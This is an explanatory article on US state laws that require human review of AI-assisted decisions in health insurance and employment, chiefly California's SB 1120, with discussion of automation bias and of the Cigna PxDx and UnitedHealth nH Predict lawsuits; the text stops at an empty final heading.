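# State laws that require a human to review AI decisions in health care and employment

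## What a human-review requirement is

A human-review requirement is a legal duty to have a person check, make or be able to reverse a decision that an AI system helped produce. Several US states have enacted such requirements, many of them for health care and employment. They cover decisions such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment and an employer's dismissal of a worker. In California, they also affect the messages that clinics send to patients.

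Suppose a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's spine. The insurer's software compares the patient's file with the insurer's criteria and recommends refusal. A physician who works for the insurer signs the recommendation, and the insurer refuses to pay. The physician may have read the file and the treating doctor's notes and independently reached the same conclusion, may have read only the software's two-line summary and found it plausible, or may have signed without reading anything. The signature looks the same in each case, which raises the question of what the physician must do for it to count as human review.

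Public statements about these laws don't specify what the reviewer has to read or whether the reviewer is free to disagree. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's new law on AI and dismissals, gave its purpose in a press release from his office: "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans". The Governor of California's announcement of the signing, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), promised that "real people review automated employment actions". Readers have to consult the statutes for the specific requirements, which differ a good deal.

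Two California laws fit the description "AI-assisted medical record review", though no single statute has that name. SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, governs health insurers that use software to help judge whether a patient needs the treatment requested. Labor Code section 4628 governs physicians who summarize an injured worker's records for a report in a workers' compensation case. Section 4628 restricts who may review and summarize the records but does not mention AI (FindLaw, 2025). The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Quality Assurance Checklist* advises that naming any AI program in the report "appears consistent" with that section.

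### Utilization review and the agencies behind it

The decision about the scan is an example of utilization review, in which an insurer or employer decides whether requested treatment is medically necessary and whether to pay for it. Medical necessity is the standard, set by clinical criteria, that treatment must meet before a health plan has to cover it. The reviewer often decides more than whether to approve or deny treatment. A definition in California's Health and Safety Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes the level of care and the intensity of a service, so a reviewer might agree that a patient needs rehabilitation but approve a cheaper setting for it.

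The treating doctor sends the plan a request, with supporting information, before treatment (insurers call this prior authorization), during it or afterwards. The plan's staff compare the request with written criteria, which in California must be based on clinical principles. If the request meets the criteria, staff may approve it themselves. If the plan intends to refuse or reduce the treatment on grounds of medical necessity, it must send the file to a licensed physician or to another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues.

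Review by a licensed professional is older than the AI laws. A California State Assembly committee summary, written while SB 1120 was still a bill, lists it under existing law. When software is used, the professional may now receive a recommendation, with reasons attached, before reading anything else.

In the United States the states do much of the regulating of health insurance, professional licences and employment, though federal law limits them in places. California divides the work among several agencies:

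- The Department of Managed Health Care regulates health care service plans, and the Department of Insurance regulates insurers. Most patients would call both kinds of company "my insurance".
- The Medical Board and the Osteopathic Medical Board license and discipline physicians. The Department of Public Health licenses hospitals and clinics.
- The Labor Commissioner enforces much of the state's employment law, from within the Department of Industrial Relations.

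Enforcement can depend on who breaks the rule. A clinic that breaks California's rule on AI-written messages to patients faces the enforcement rules for licensed clinics, while a physician who does so answers to a medical board.

### Automated decision systems and automation bias

Employment laws use the term "automated decision system" for software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision used to judge people, for example at work. California's statutory definition, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires the process to derive from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. The process must also issue "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and that output must assist or replace human discretion in a way that materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

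These definitions determine which tools a law covers. SB 1120 applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which includes a simple checklist program with no machine learning. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a broad law on automated decisions about consumers and workers, excludes tools that people use solely to summarize or organize information for human review. But a summary can also influence a decision. If software condenses 800 pages of records into three and omits the one abnormal test result, a person who reads only those three pages will decide without knowing about it. Section 4628 addresses that risk for a narrow class of physicians by regulating the summary itself.

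Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in aviation and health care. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice when it is wrong. The insurer's physician could make either error. If the software didn't flag a note about numbness in the patient's legs, the physician might never look for it. The physician might also have the note on the screen and sign the refusal anyway.

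According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias leads clinicians to accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. The same paper describes a related problem, automation complacency: people are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Those conditions are hard to avoid in an office that processes requests all day. A good tool may even worsen complacency, since a reviewer who has seen it be right two hundred times has little reason to open the next file.

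### The four legal forms

Legislatures have written human-review requirements in four main forms, which put very different demands on the reviewer.

A *reserved decision* is one that the law allows only a licensed or otherwise qualified person to make, whatever tools that person uses. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may determine medical necessity, though software may inform the decision. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), guidance for insurers, repeats that the tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. On paper, this is the most demanding form of human-review requirement, but it can be hard to tell from outside whether the person made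 the decision or adopted the software's.

A *ban on sole reliance* forbids basing a decision on an AI output alone but does not specify how much a person must add. From July 1, 2027, SB 947 bars California employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who glances at a personnel file before confirming a dismissal could argue that the software was not the only basis. SB 947 narrows that gap by also requiring employers who rely "primarily" on the software to have a person corroborate the result. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, treat "solely" and "primarily" as separate tests, and they found no other state with a ban on sole reliance for discipline and dismissal.

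When a law treats *review as an exemption*, human review is optional but frees the user of AI from another duty. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics and other health care providers to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic can therefore comply without a reviewer if it tells the patient that AI wrote the message and how to reach a human. The legislature treated review and disclosure as substitutes, which makes sense only if the review is good enough to replace the disclaimer.

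A *right of appeal to a human* lets a person affected by an automated decision have a human reconsider it. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 gives this right to people who receive an adverse outcome in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Reviewing only the decisions that people dispute costs less than reviewing all of them. But the original decision stands for anyone who does not know about the right or is too ill or busy to use it.

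The physician with the scan request would have a different job under each form. If the law reserves the decision for a human, the physician has to make it. If the law only bans relying solely on the software, the physician has to contribute something beyond its output, though how much may be unclear. Under an exemption, the insurer could send the patient a notice instead of using the physician. Under a right of appeal, the physician would see the file only if the patient objected.

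Actual laws combine these forms. California's privacy regulations let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions, but a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Six questions for any such law

A requirement's form alone is a poor guide to how much checking will take place. Reserving the decision for a human who has no time to read the file may protect a patient less than a well-run appeal. The answers to six questions show how much checking to expect.

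1. *What triggers the duty?* The trigger may be the type of decision, the type of software or the degree of reliance on it. Colorado's law applies when an output "materially" influences a decision; SB 947 has its separate thresholds of sole and primary reliance. A high threshold gives a company a reason to describe its software as a minor input.

2. *Who must review?* SB 1120 calls for a licensed professional with competence in the clinical issues, and section 4628 looks to the physician who signs the report. SB 947 requires only "a human". Colorado lets the company designate the reviewer but insists on training.

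3. *What must the reviewer read?* This may matter more than any other item, because a person who sees only the software's output has little to check it against. SB 1120 lists the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. For a patient message under AB 3030, the provider must read and review the message itself; the text does not mention the underlying record.

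4. *Does the reviewer have the time and authority to disagree?* Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires authority to override the decision, and adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output". That is an unusually direct response to automation bias, though it would be difficult to prove in a single case. Time gets less attention. SB 1120 keeps deadlines for the insurer, normally five business days and at most 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum time for the person who reads the file.

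5. *What record remains?* A California plan that refuses treatment must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, along with clinical reasons. This makes someone answerable. It does not show whether that professional opened the patient's file. Colorado will require companies to keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance, and under SB 947 an employer that relied primarily on the software must tell the dismissed worker that a human reviewed the decision.

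6. *What is the sanction, and who can impose it?* SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, a small sum beside the cost of a wrongful dismissal, though other remedies are available in court. A report that breaks section 4628 is inadmissible as evidence, and nobody has to pay for it. That gives the opposing side in a compensation case a direct interest in finding the violation, whereas a patient whose insurer refused a scan will seldom know how the physician reached the decision.

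## California's Physicians Make Decisions Act: AI and insurers' review of medical records

SB 1120 regulates the software that California health insurers use in utilization review and allows only licensed professionals to deny care. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in February 2024. The governor approved it on September 28, 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), and it took effect on January 1, 2025.

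The bill amended two statutes. Section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code applies to health care service plans, which the Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) regulates. Section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code imposes equivalent duties on insurers that the Department of Insurance regulates. Section 1367.01 affects far more people, because DMHC regulates 97% of enrollment in state-regulated commercial and public health plans, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

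### An older duty and what SB 1120 added

Subdivision (e) of the California Legislature's *§ 1367.01* (2024) contains the older rule that requires a clinician to make these refusals. Under it, "no individual" without the required license and competence may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. A plan that let a clerk refuse an MRI scan on those grounds in 2023 was already breaking the rule.

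Software was a harder case because a program is not an individual. A plan could have argued that subdivision (e) restricted only which people could deny care. The problem had already come up in the 2021–2022 session of the California Legislature, when a bill on the same section criticized "computer-generated denials".

SB 1120 closes that gap by forbidding the tool itself to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Subdivision (e) covers only denying and modifying. SB 1120 also lists the material that the professional must review and consider, whereas subdivision (e) requires competence but lists no material. The draft analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), prepared for a July 2024 hearing, required the decision-maker only to consider the provider's recommendation. Legislators later added the word "reviewing".

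Despite the act's popular title, any licensed health care professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the request can make the decision, even if they are not a physician.

### Duties that attach to the software

Subdivision (k) contains eleven conditions that a plan must ensure its tool meets. The plan carries this duty even when a contractor runs the software, which matters in California because plans often delegate utilization review to medical groups. The tool must base its determination on the following, "as applicable":

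- the patient's medical or other clinical history
- the individual clinical circumstances, as the requesting provider presents them
- other relevant clinical information in the patient's record

A related condition bars the tool from basing its determination solely on a group dataset. The Assembly committee's analysis illustrates the danger with a hospital model trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. The model recommended sending asthmatics home because asthmatics in the data had died less often than other patients. They had died less often only because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care.

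The group-dataset rule is hard to apply to modern prediction tools, since nearly all of them learn from data about groups. Suppose a program uses a patient's age, diagnosis and living situation to estimate days of rehabilitation from the records of similar patients. A plan could argue that the tool considers individual circumstances, and a patient could argue that it only picks the matching group average. Both readings are possible because the statute does not define "group dataset".

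The tool must also not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law, and the plan must apply it "fairly and equitably". The plan must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and revise it to maximize accuracy, though the law sets no interval. Patient data may be used only for its stated purpose. The tool must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. Read literally, this condition would be breached by a single harmful error, however carefully the plan had tested the tool.

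The tool must be open to inspection by DMHC and by the Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program for people on low incomes. Patients and their doctors do not get this access. The committee's July draft required the tool to be open to inspection but did not specify by whom.

Plans must describe the use and oversight of their tools in their written utilization review policies, which they must give to anyone who asks. However, a patient who receives a refusal may never think to ask. The refusal letter must explain the reasons and criteria for the decision, but it need not mention that software was used.

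### One request, from arrival to refusal

In the spinal MRI example, the doctor's office sends the plan a request on a Monday, with all the notes and test results the plan needs. The software compares the file with the plan's written criteria. If the file meets them, the plan can approve the scan that day.

If the file does not meet the criteria, the software may pass it on, with or without a recommendation, but may not refuse the scan. A licensed professional must then review the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances before deciding. The decision is due by the following Monday, so any time the file waits in a queue leaves less time for the review.

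Suppose the professional refuses on Friday. The plan must tell the doctor within 24 hours, initially by telephone or fax, and write to the patient by Tuesday. The California Legislature set these limits in section 1367.01:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Decide an ordinary request | Five business days after the plan receives the information it reasonably needs and has requested |
| Decide an urgent request | 72 hours after the plan receives that information, or less if federal law sets a shorter limit |
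| Decide on care already given, and tell the patient | 30 days after the plan receives the necessary information |
| Tell the requesting provider of a decision made before or during treatment | 24 hours after the decision |
| Write to the patient about a denial, delay or modification before treatment | Two business days after the decision |

The health plan may not stop treatment already under way until it has notified the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a suitable care plan.

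A partial approval must also come from the professional, because it modifies the doctor's request. If a doctor asks for twelve sessions of physical therapy and the software's criteria support only six, the software can approve all twelve or pass the file to a person.

A plan may take longer to decide if it lacks necessary information, needs an expert reviewer or has asked for a further reasonable examination. It must tell the doctor and the patient in writing what it is waiting for and when it expects to decide. Once it has the information, the ordinary or urgent time limit applies. A program that automatically requests more records can therefore postpone a decision without refusing anything. A patient might call that a delay by software, which the law forbids, but the plan would reply that it was waiting for documents and had not yet judged medical necessity. Plans may request only reasonably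 necessary information, which gives the patient some protection.

### Automatic approvals

The statute implicitly permits software to approve a request, because its prohibition covers denying, delaying and modifying but not approving. The conditions for tools also refer to the tool's own "determination", which would make little sense if software could never make one.

One sentence in the Act, however, arguably requires a licensed professional to make approvals too, because it reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for such a professional. The Legislature added that wording on August 23, 2024, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. The previous version had reserved only decisions to deny, delay or modify care.

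DMHC adopted the narrower reading. *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (Phillips, 2024), a letter from the department's licensing office to all plans, described the professional's role as making "denials, delays and/or modifications". The California Department of Insurance's guidance repeated the broader statutory sentence and did not discuss approvals. A plan regulated by DMHC can therefore automate approvals with more confidence than an insurer regulated by the Department of Insurance.

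It makes sense to treat approvals and refusals differently. A plan has a financial reason to look for mistaken approvals, but mistaken refusals save it money and may leave patients untreated.

When software automatically approves the easy requests, though, the reviewer sees only the files it did not approve. They know this even if the plan hides the software's recommendation, so receiving a file at all suggests to them that the request should be denied.

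### What the text leaves open

The statute sets no minimum time for reading a file and no maximum number of files per day. A reviewer who spends forty seconds on the MRI request could still claim to have reviewed and considered the required material. A regulator could challenge that claim if the record ran to hundreds of pages, but would need evidence of how long the reviewer had the file open, which the law does not require plans to keep.

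A plan may also show the reviewer the software's recommendation before the medical record, since the act does not require the professional to form an independent view first. This order could considerably affect the reviewer's decision because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated recommendations.

The law's largest gap is that the tool must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking", but the statute does not define "supplant". On a formal reading, a plan complies if a professional issues every refusal. On a stricter reading, the software has supplanted a professional who accepts nearly every recommendation without independent thought. A high rate of agreement would not prove that this had happened, because good software and a careful physician should often agree.

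It is also unclear whose decisions the phrase protects. Elsewhere in section 1367.01, "provider" usually means the doctor or clinic that requests the treatment, and the section expressly keeps plans from counting as health care providers. The phrase might therefore protect the treating doctor's judgment from the insurer's software. But the Department of Insurance's guidance describes provider decision-making as "including determinations of medical necessity", which suggests that the phrase protects the insurer's reviewer. The guidance sets no standard for telling when a tool has supplanted someone's decision-making. The law firm Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* concluded that the industry probably needed more specific guidance.

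### The physicians' case and the insurers' case

The California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI tools can improve access to care but have a record of inaccuracy and bias. It warned that software could deny patients essential services unless providers were guaranteed final approval whenever insurers used such tools. Becker made a similar argument and said the bill would not discourage companies from using the technology.

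Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, gave the most specific reasons for a human check. It argued that people can enter wrong data or give a factor the wrong weight, and that medical research can move ahead of the software's criteria. It also said that bias in past care can carry over into the system, and that some cases need judgment that statistical patterns can't provide. A physician can correct for these problems only by looking beyond the software's output, so these reasons support requiring a careful review much more than requiring only a physician's signature.

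The health plans' three trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They wrote that insurers had used automated tools for years, that the tools were "not used in isolation" and that health professionals monitored them. They objected mainly to a draft provision that would have required the reviewer to work in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting provider. They said this would add unnecessary cost, since the law already required a competent reviewer and let patients take disputes to independent medical review.

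The Assembly committee's synopsis says the associations objected to final approval by a licensed professional, but in the letter it quotes, they objected to specialty matching. The enacted law has no specialty requirement, so the associations won that point. The Senate had already passed its version 37 to 0, and the Assembly Health Committee had approved the bill 16 to 0.

If the associations described their practice accurately, SB 1120 required little change, because professionals were already making the decisions. Whether that description was accurate depends on what those professionals did with each file, which 2023 lawsuits over denials by Cigna and UnitedHealth had already called into question. The associations' argument about independent medical review is weaker, because that process helps only patients who appeal.

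### Plans outside the law

Many Californians with employer coverage fall outside SB 1120 because of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans, but states can still regulate insurance, including coverage that an employer buys from an insurer. The insurance broker Baldwin (2025) notes that California applies its group-plan rules to these fully insured plans.

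An employer that pays its workers' medical claims from its own funds has a self-funded plan, and ERISA bars states from treating such a plan as an insurer. Large employers often choose this arrangement and hire an insurance company to process the claims. SB 1120 may therefore protect only one of two people whose cards carry the same insurer's name, and the cards don't necessarily show which one.

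SB 1120 also does not cover Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide federal Medicare benefits. DMHC licenses these plans, but it has authority only over administrative matters and financial solvency. Phillips's letter excludes them from the 2024 laws it lists unless an entry specifies otherwise, and the entry for SB 1120 does not include them. In support of the bill, the Assembly committee cited, among other cases, a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm on Medicare Advantage patients, whom SB 1120 would not have protected.

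The statute applies to Medi-Cal plans only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals. Phillips wrote in December 2024 that the state had not yet obtained the approvals and that Medi-Cal plans "therefore" had to demonstrate compliance until further notice. The reasoning seems backwards, and the original sentence may be missing a "not".

### Guidance, audits and penalties

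DMHC can impose an administrative penalty for each failure to meet any requirement of section 1367.01, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The section does not specify the amount of the penalty. A willful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime.

Phillips first required plans to report to DMHC by March 21, 2025, whether and how they or their contractors used AI or other software in utilization review. Plans that used such tools had to submit updated policies and affirm that they met each condition, including that the tool cause no harm. The filings should have given DMHC an inventory of the software in use, but no public summary of them appears to exist. The affirmations also come from the regulated companies themselves, so checking their accuracy requires later inspection.

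The Department of Insurance issued its guidance in May 2025, and most of it restates the statute. It mainly adds a connection between the statute and federal rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibit discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Insurers subject to those rules must keep checking whether their tools risk discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and must reduce that risk.

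DMHC inspects plans through medical surveys, which are audits of their operations. It must review compliance with section 1367.01 in each periodic survey and discuss it in the report. Routine surveys take place every three years. In 2024, DMHC licensed 140 plans and completed 24 routine surveys. A plan surveyed just before SB 1120 took effect might not face another routine survey until late 2027. When surveyors find a deficiency, DMHC requires a corrective action plan. It typically refers a case for enforcement only when the deficiency recurs or the correction is inadequate.

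The closest public penalty is the $500,000 fine California imposed on Cigna in autumn 2025. Becker's Payer Issues' *12 payers recently fined by states* reports that Cigna had denied claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgment. The report does not mention AI, and subdivision (e) would support such a fine even without SB 1120.

Other recent penalties concern what happens after a refusal. In January 2026, DMHC fined Anthem Blue Cross $15 million for longstanding failures in handling members' complaints (DMHC, 2026). It also fined Blue Shield of California for failing 121 times in 2024 to answer the department's questions about complaints properly and on time. No published penalty appears to be based on the AI provisions of SB 1120. The public record does not show whether plans are complying or regulators have not yet looked closely at the tools.

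### How often independent reviewers overturn refusals

Independent medical review is the closest public measure of whether insurers wrongly deny care. A patient first files a grievance with the plan. If the plan rejects the grievance or has not resolved it after 30 days, the patient can apply to DMHC. Patients with urgent cases can apply immediately. Doctors independent of the plan then decide whether it should provide the treatment, and the plan must follow their decision.

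DMHC resolved 3,477 of these reviews in 2024. The independent doctors overturned the plan's decision in 51% of the cases and upheld it in 27%, and the plan reversed itself in the other 22%. About 73% of the patients whose cases qualified therefore received the treatment they had asked for. The doctors sided with the patient in about two-thirds of the cases they decided.

These figures come from 2024, the last year before SB 1120 took effect, so they are a baseline for the law. An older duty already required a licensed professional to make every refusal on grounds of medical necessity, but independent doctors still rejected many of the refusals that reached them.

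The overturn rate cannot be applied to refusals in general, because few patients get as far as a review. DMHC's full-service plans had about 30.2 million members in 2024, or roughly 8,700 for each resolved review. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to persist. Use of reviews also varies greatly between plans. Anthem Blue Cross had 4.37 per 10,000 members, while Alameda Alliance for Health had 0.17. Medi-Cal members accounted for only 9.3% of reviews, although government-sponsored coverage made up more than half of enrollment. Medi-Cal members can ask for a state administrative hearing instead, which may explain part of the difference.

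Later figures will not isolate the law's effect either. Independent doctors judge whether the patient needs the treatment, not how the plan reached its decision, so their rulings don't show whether the plan's reviewer read the records carefully. The overturn rate could also fall either because plans stopped making weak refusals or because patients with good cases stopped appealing.

DMHC's public dataset, *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*, contains every decision since January 1, 2001, so researchers can compare the years before and after SB 1120. To attribute a change to the AI rules, they would also need to know which refusals involved software. A bill in the 2025–2026 session of the California Legislature would require plans to report how many denied claims AI had processed, adjudicated or reviewed at any point, and DMHC to publish the figures for each plan. Another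 bill that session would penalize plans when reviews reverse more than half of the contested refusals in a category of care.

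## Physician sign-off in practice: the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

SB 1120 relies on licensed professionals to keep an insurer's software from refusing care on its own. Insurers employed such professionals long before the law, and two lawsuits filed in 2023 concern what those professionals did. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals in bulk after software selected the claims. UnitedHealth's software forecast how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation, and the plaintiffs say staff had to keep to the forecast. Neither case has reached trial, and the judges have ruled mainly on which legal claims may proceed. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

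### Cigna's PxDx system

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor's office bills an insurer, the claim carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure, and PxDx compares the claim with that list. If the codes match the list, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, who can deny it as not medically necessary.

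In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the system, based on company documents and interviews with former employees. It described the case of Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. The medical director who signed the refusal letter had turned down about 60,000 claims in one month.

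Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica noted in a later article that the figures come from internal spreadsheets. At that rate, the refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, roughly the work of 70 full-time doctors over the same two months.

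Former employees said that doctors signed off on refusals in batches without seeing patient records, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds. Even an alert doctor working this way can't catch the software's mistakes.

### Why cheap refusals matter

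Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010, led the team that built PxDx. An insurer would normally have a nurse screen a claim and a medical director review it before refusing payment. Former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so Cigna spent less by paying for a cheap test than by refusing to.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it later did. While it was considering the change, it paid every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. According to a company presentation, listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and would also "create a negative customer experience".

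Before PxDx, Cigna paid claims for that test automatically, without a doctor reading them. The duty to have a doctor review refusals had protected patients partly by making small claims too expensive to refuse. Patients lost that protection once a doctor could sign fifty refusals at a time, even though a doctor's name still appeared on every letter.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would do so after a PxDx refusal.

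### Cigna's answer

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care, as Cigna pointed out, but a denial may still leave the patient with a bill.

Cigna gave a fuller defense in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case. It wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other number. It also argued that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies already based on medical research.

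That last argument has some merit, since a doctor may need very little time to apply a policy that correctly excludes a test for a given diagnosis. But the diagnosis code may be incomplete, and the patient's record may contain another reason for the test. Cigna said that the medical director saw the information on the claim, but it did not say that anyone opened the record. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked information as basic as the patient's race and gender.

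In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". As both sides describe it, the system needs no machine learning, and many people would not call it AI. The label would make little difference under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool".

### The California ruling on "pushing the button"

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in a case called *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in the same way. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The results for the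 six plaintiffs were mixed:

| Claim | Basis | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under the federal benefits law ERISA | The plan covered the treatment | Dismissed for all six, who had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Cigna used PxDx although plan documents promised a decision by a medical director | Continues for three |
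| California's Unfair Competition Law | Cigna broke the state rule that only a licensed professional may refuse care | Continues for two |

Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors operated the system. Drozd rejected this reading of the plan. He held that, even assuming the plan gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret its terms, it did not let an algorithm make the decision merely "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

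Drozd took the same view of subdivision (e) of section 1367.01, the older California rule that SB 1120 later supplemented. If the allegations are true, he wrote, the software denied the claims, and the doctors could not even oversee it at 1.2 seconds per claim. This is the closest any ruling in the two cases comes to defining inadequate review. However, it depends on the 1.2-second figure, which Cigna disputes, and Drozd set no minimum time.

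The ruling could also help defend California's SB 1120 against the objection that ERISA overrides it. Drozd found that subdivision (e) falls within ERISA's exception for insurance regulation because it changes the bargain insurers may offer, so Californians can no longer accept refusals by unlicensed people or software in return for a lower premium. SB 1120 amended the same section, although Drozd did not consider it.

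Drozd did make one finding of fact, which favored Cigna. He concluded that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the policy applied. The three plaintiffs had no such letters and offered no evidence to the contrary.

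By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Drozd had dismissed Rentsch's state-law claim because it was filed too late, so apparently only Dababneh can still argue that Cigna broke section 1367.01. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked the court to set October 29, 2026, as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

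No court had decided by then whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims as the law and the plans required. California's 2025 fine against Cigna is closer to an official finding, but the published account of the fine does not mention AI.

### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict forecast

UnitedHealth used its software at an earlier stage, while patients were still receiving care. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict for people who leave hospital and need further treatment, for example in a nursing home. According to Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

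The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man with private Medicare Advantage coverage who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's summary, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that medical records reflect the fractures, that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf, and that the company did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies most of the other allegations or says it lacks the knowledge to answer them.

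The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict overrode the judgment of patients' doctors. They rely partly on reporting by the health news site STAT, which found that naviHealth had set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast length. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the original complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts.

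On a 20-day forecast, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room to respond to a slow recovery. A target for the average across many patients would leave more room, since one patient's longer stay could offset another's shorter one. Either way, staff would have a reason to treat the forecast as normal and any departure from it as needing justification.

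UnitedHealthcare responds that the tool helps providers assess what care a patient needs and does not make final coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. That could be true even if the allegations about targets are too, because a physician might sign every denial while the staff who prepare the cases work toward the date the software supplied.

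### The alleged 90% error rate

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint and refers only to refusals that patients challenged. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of those were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 refusals would never be reviewed on appeal.

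As with California's independent medical reviews, the reversal rate for disputed refusals can't be applied to all refusals. High reversal rates are also common among Medicare Advantage plans. In 2023, these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. The gap between 12% and 0.2% suggests that the two figures measure different things.

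A high reversal rate is still a warning sign. It means that someone who looked again usually disagreed with the insurer, perhaps sometimes because the patient had sent new information. It does not show whether any mistake came from the software, the staff who used it or the physician who signed.

### What remains of the UnitedHealth case

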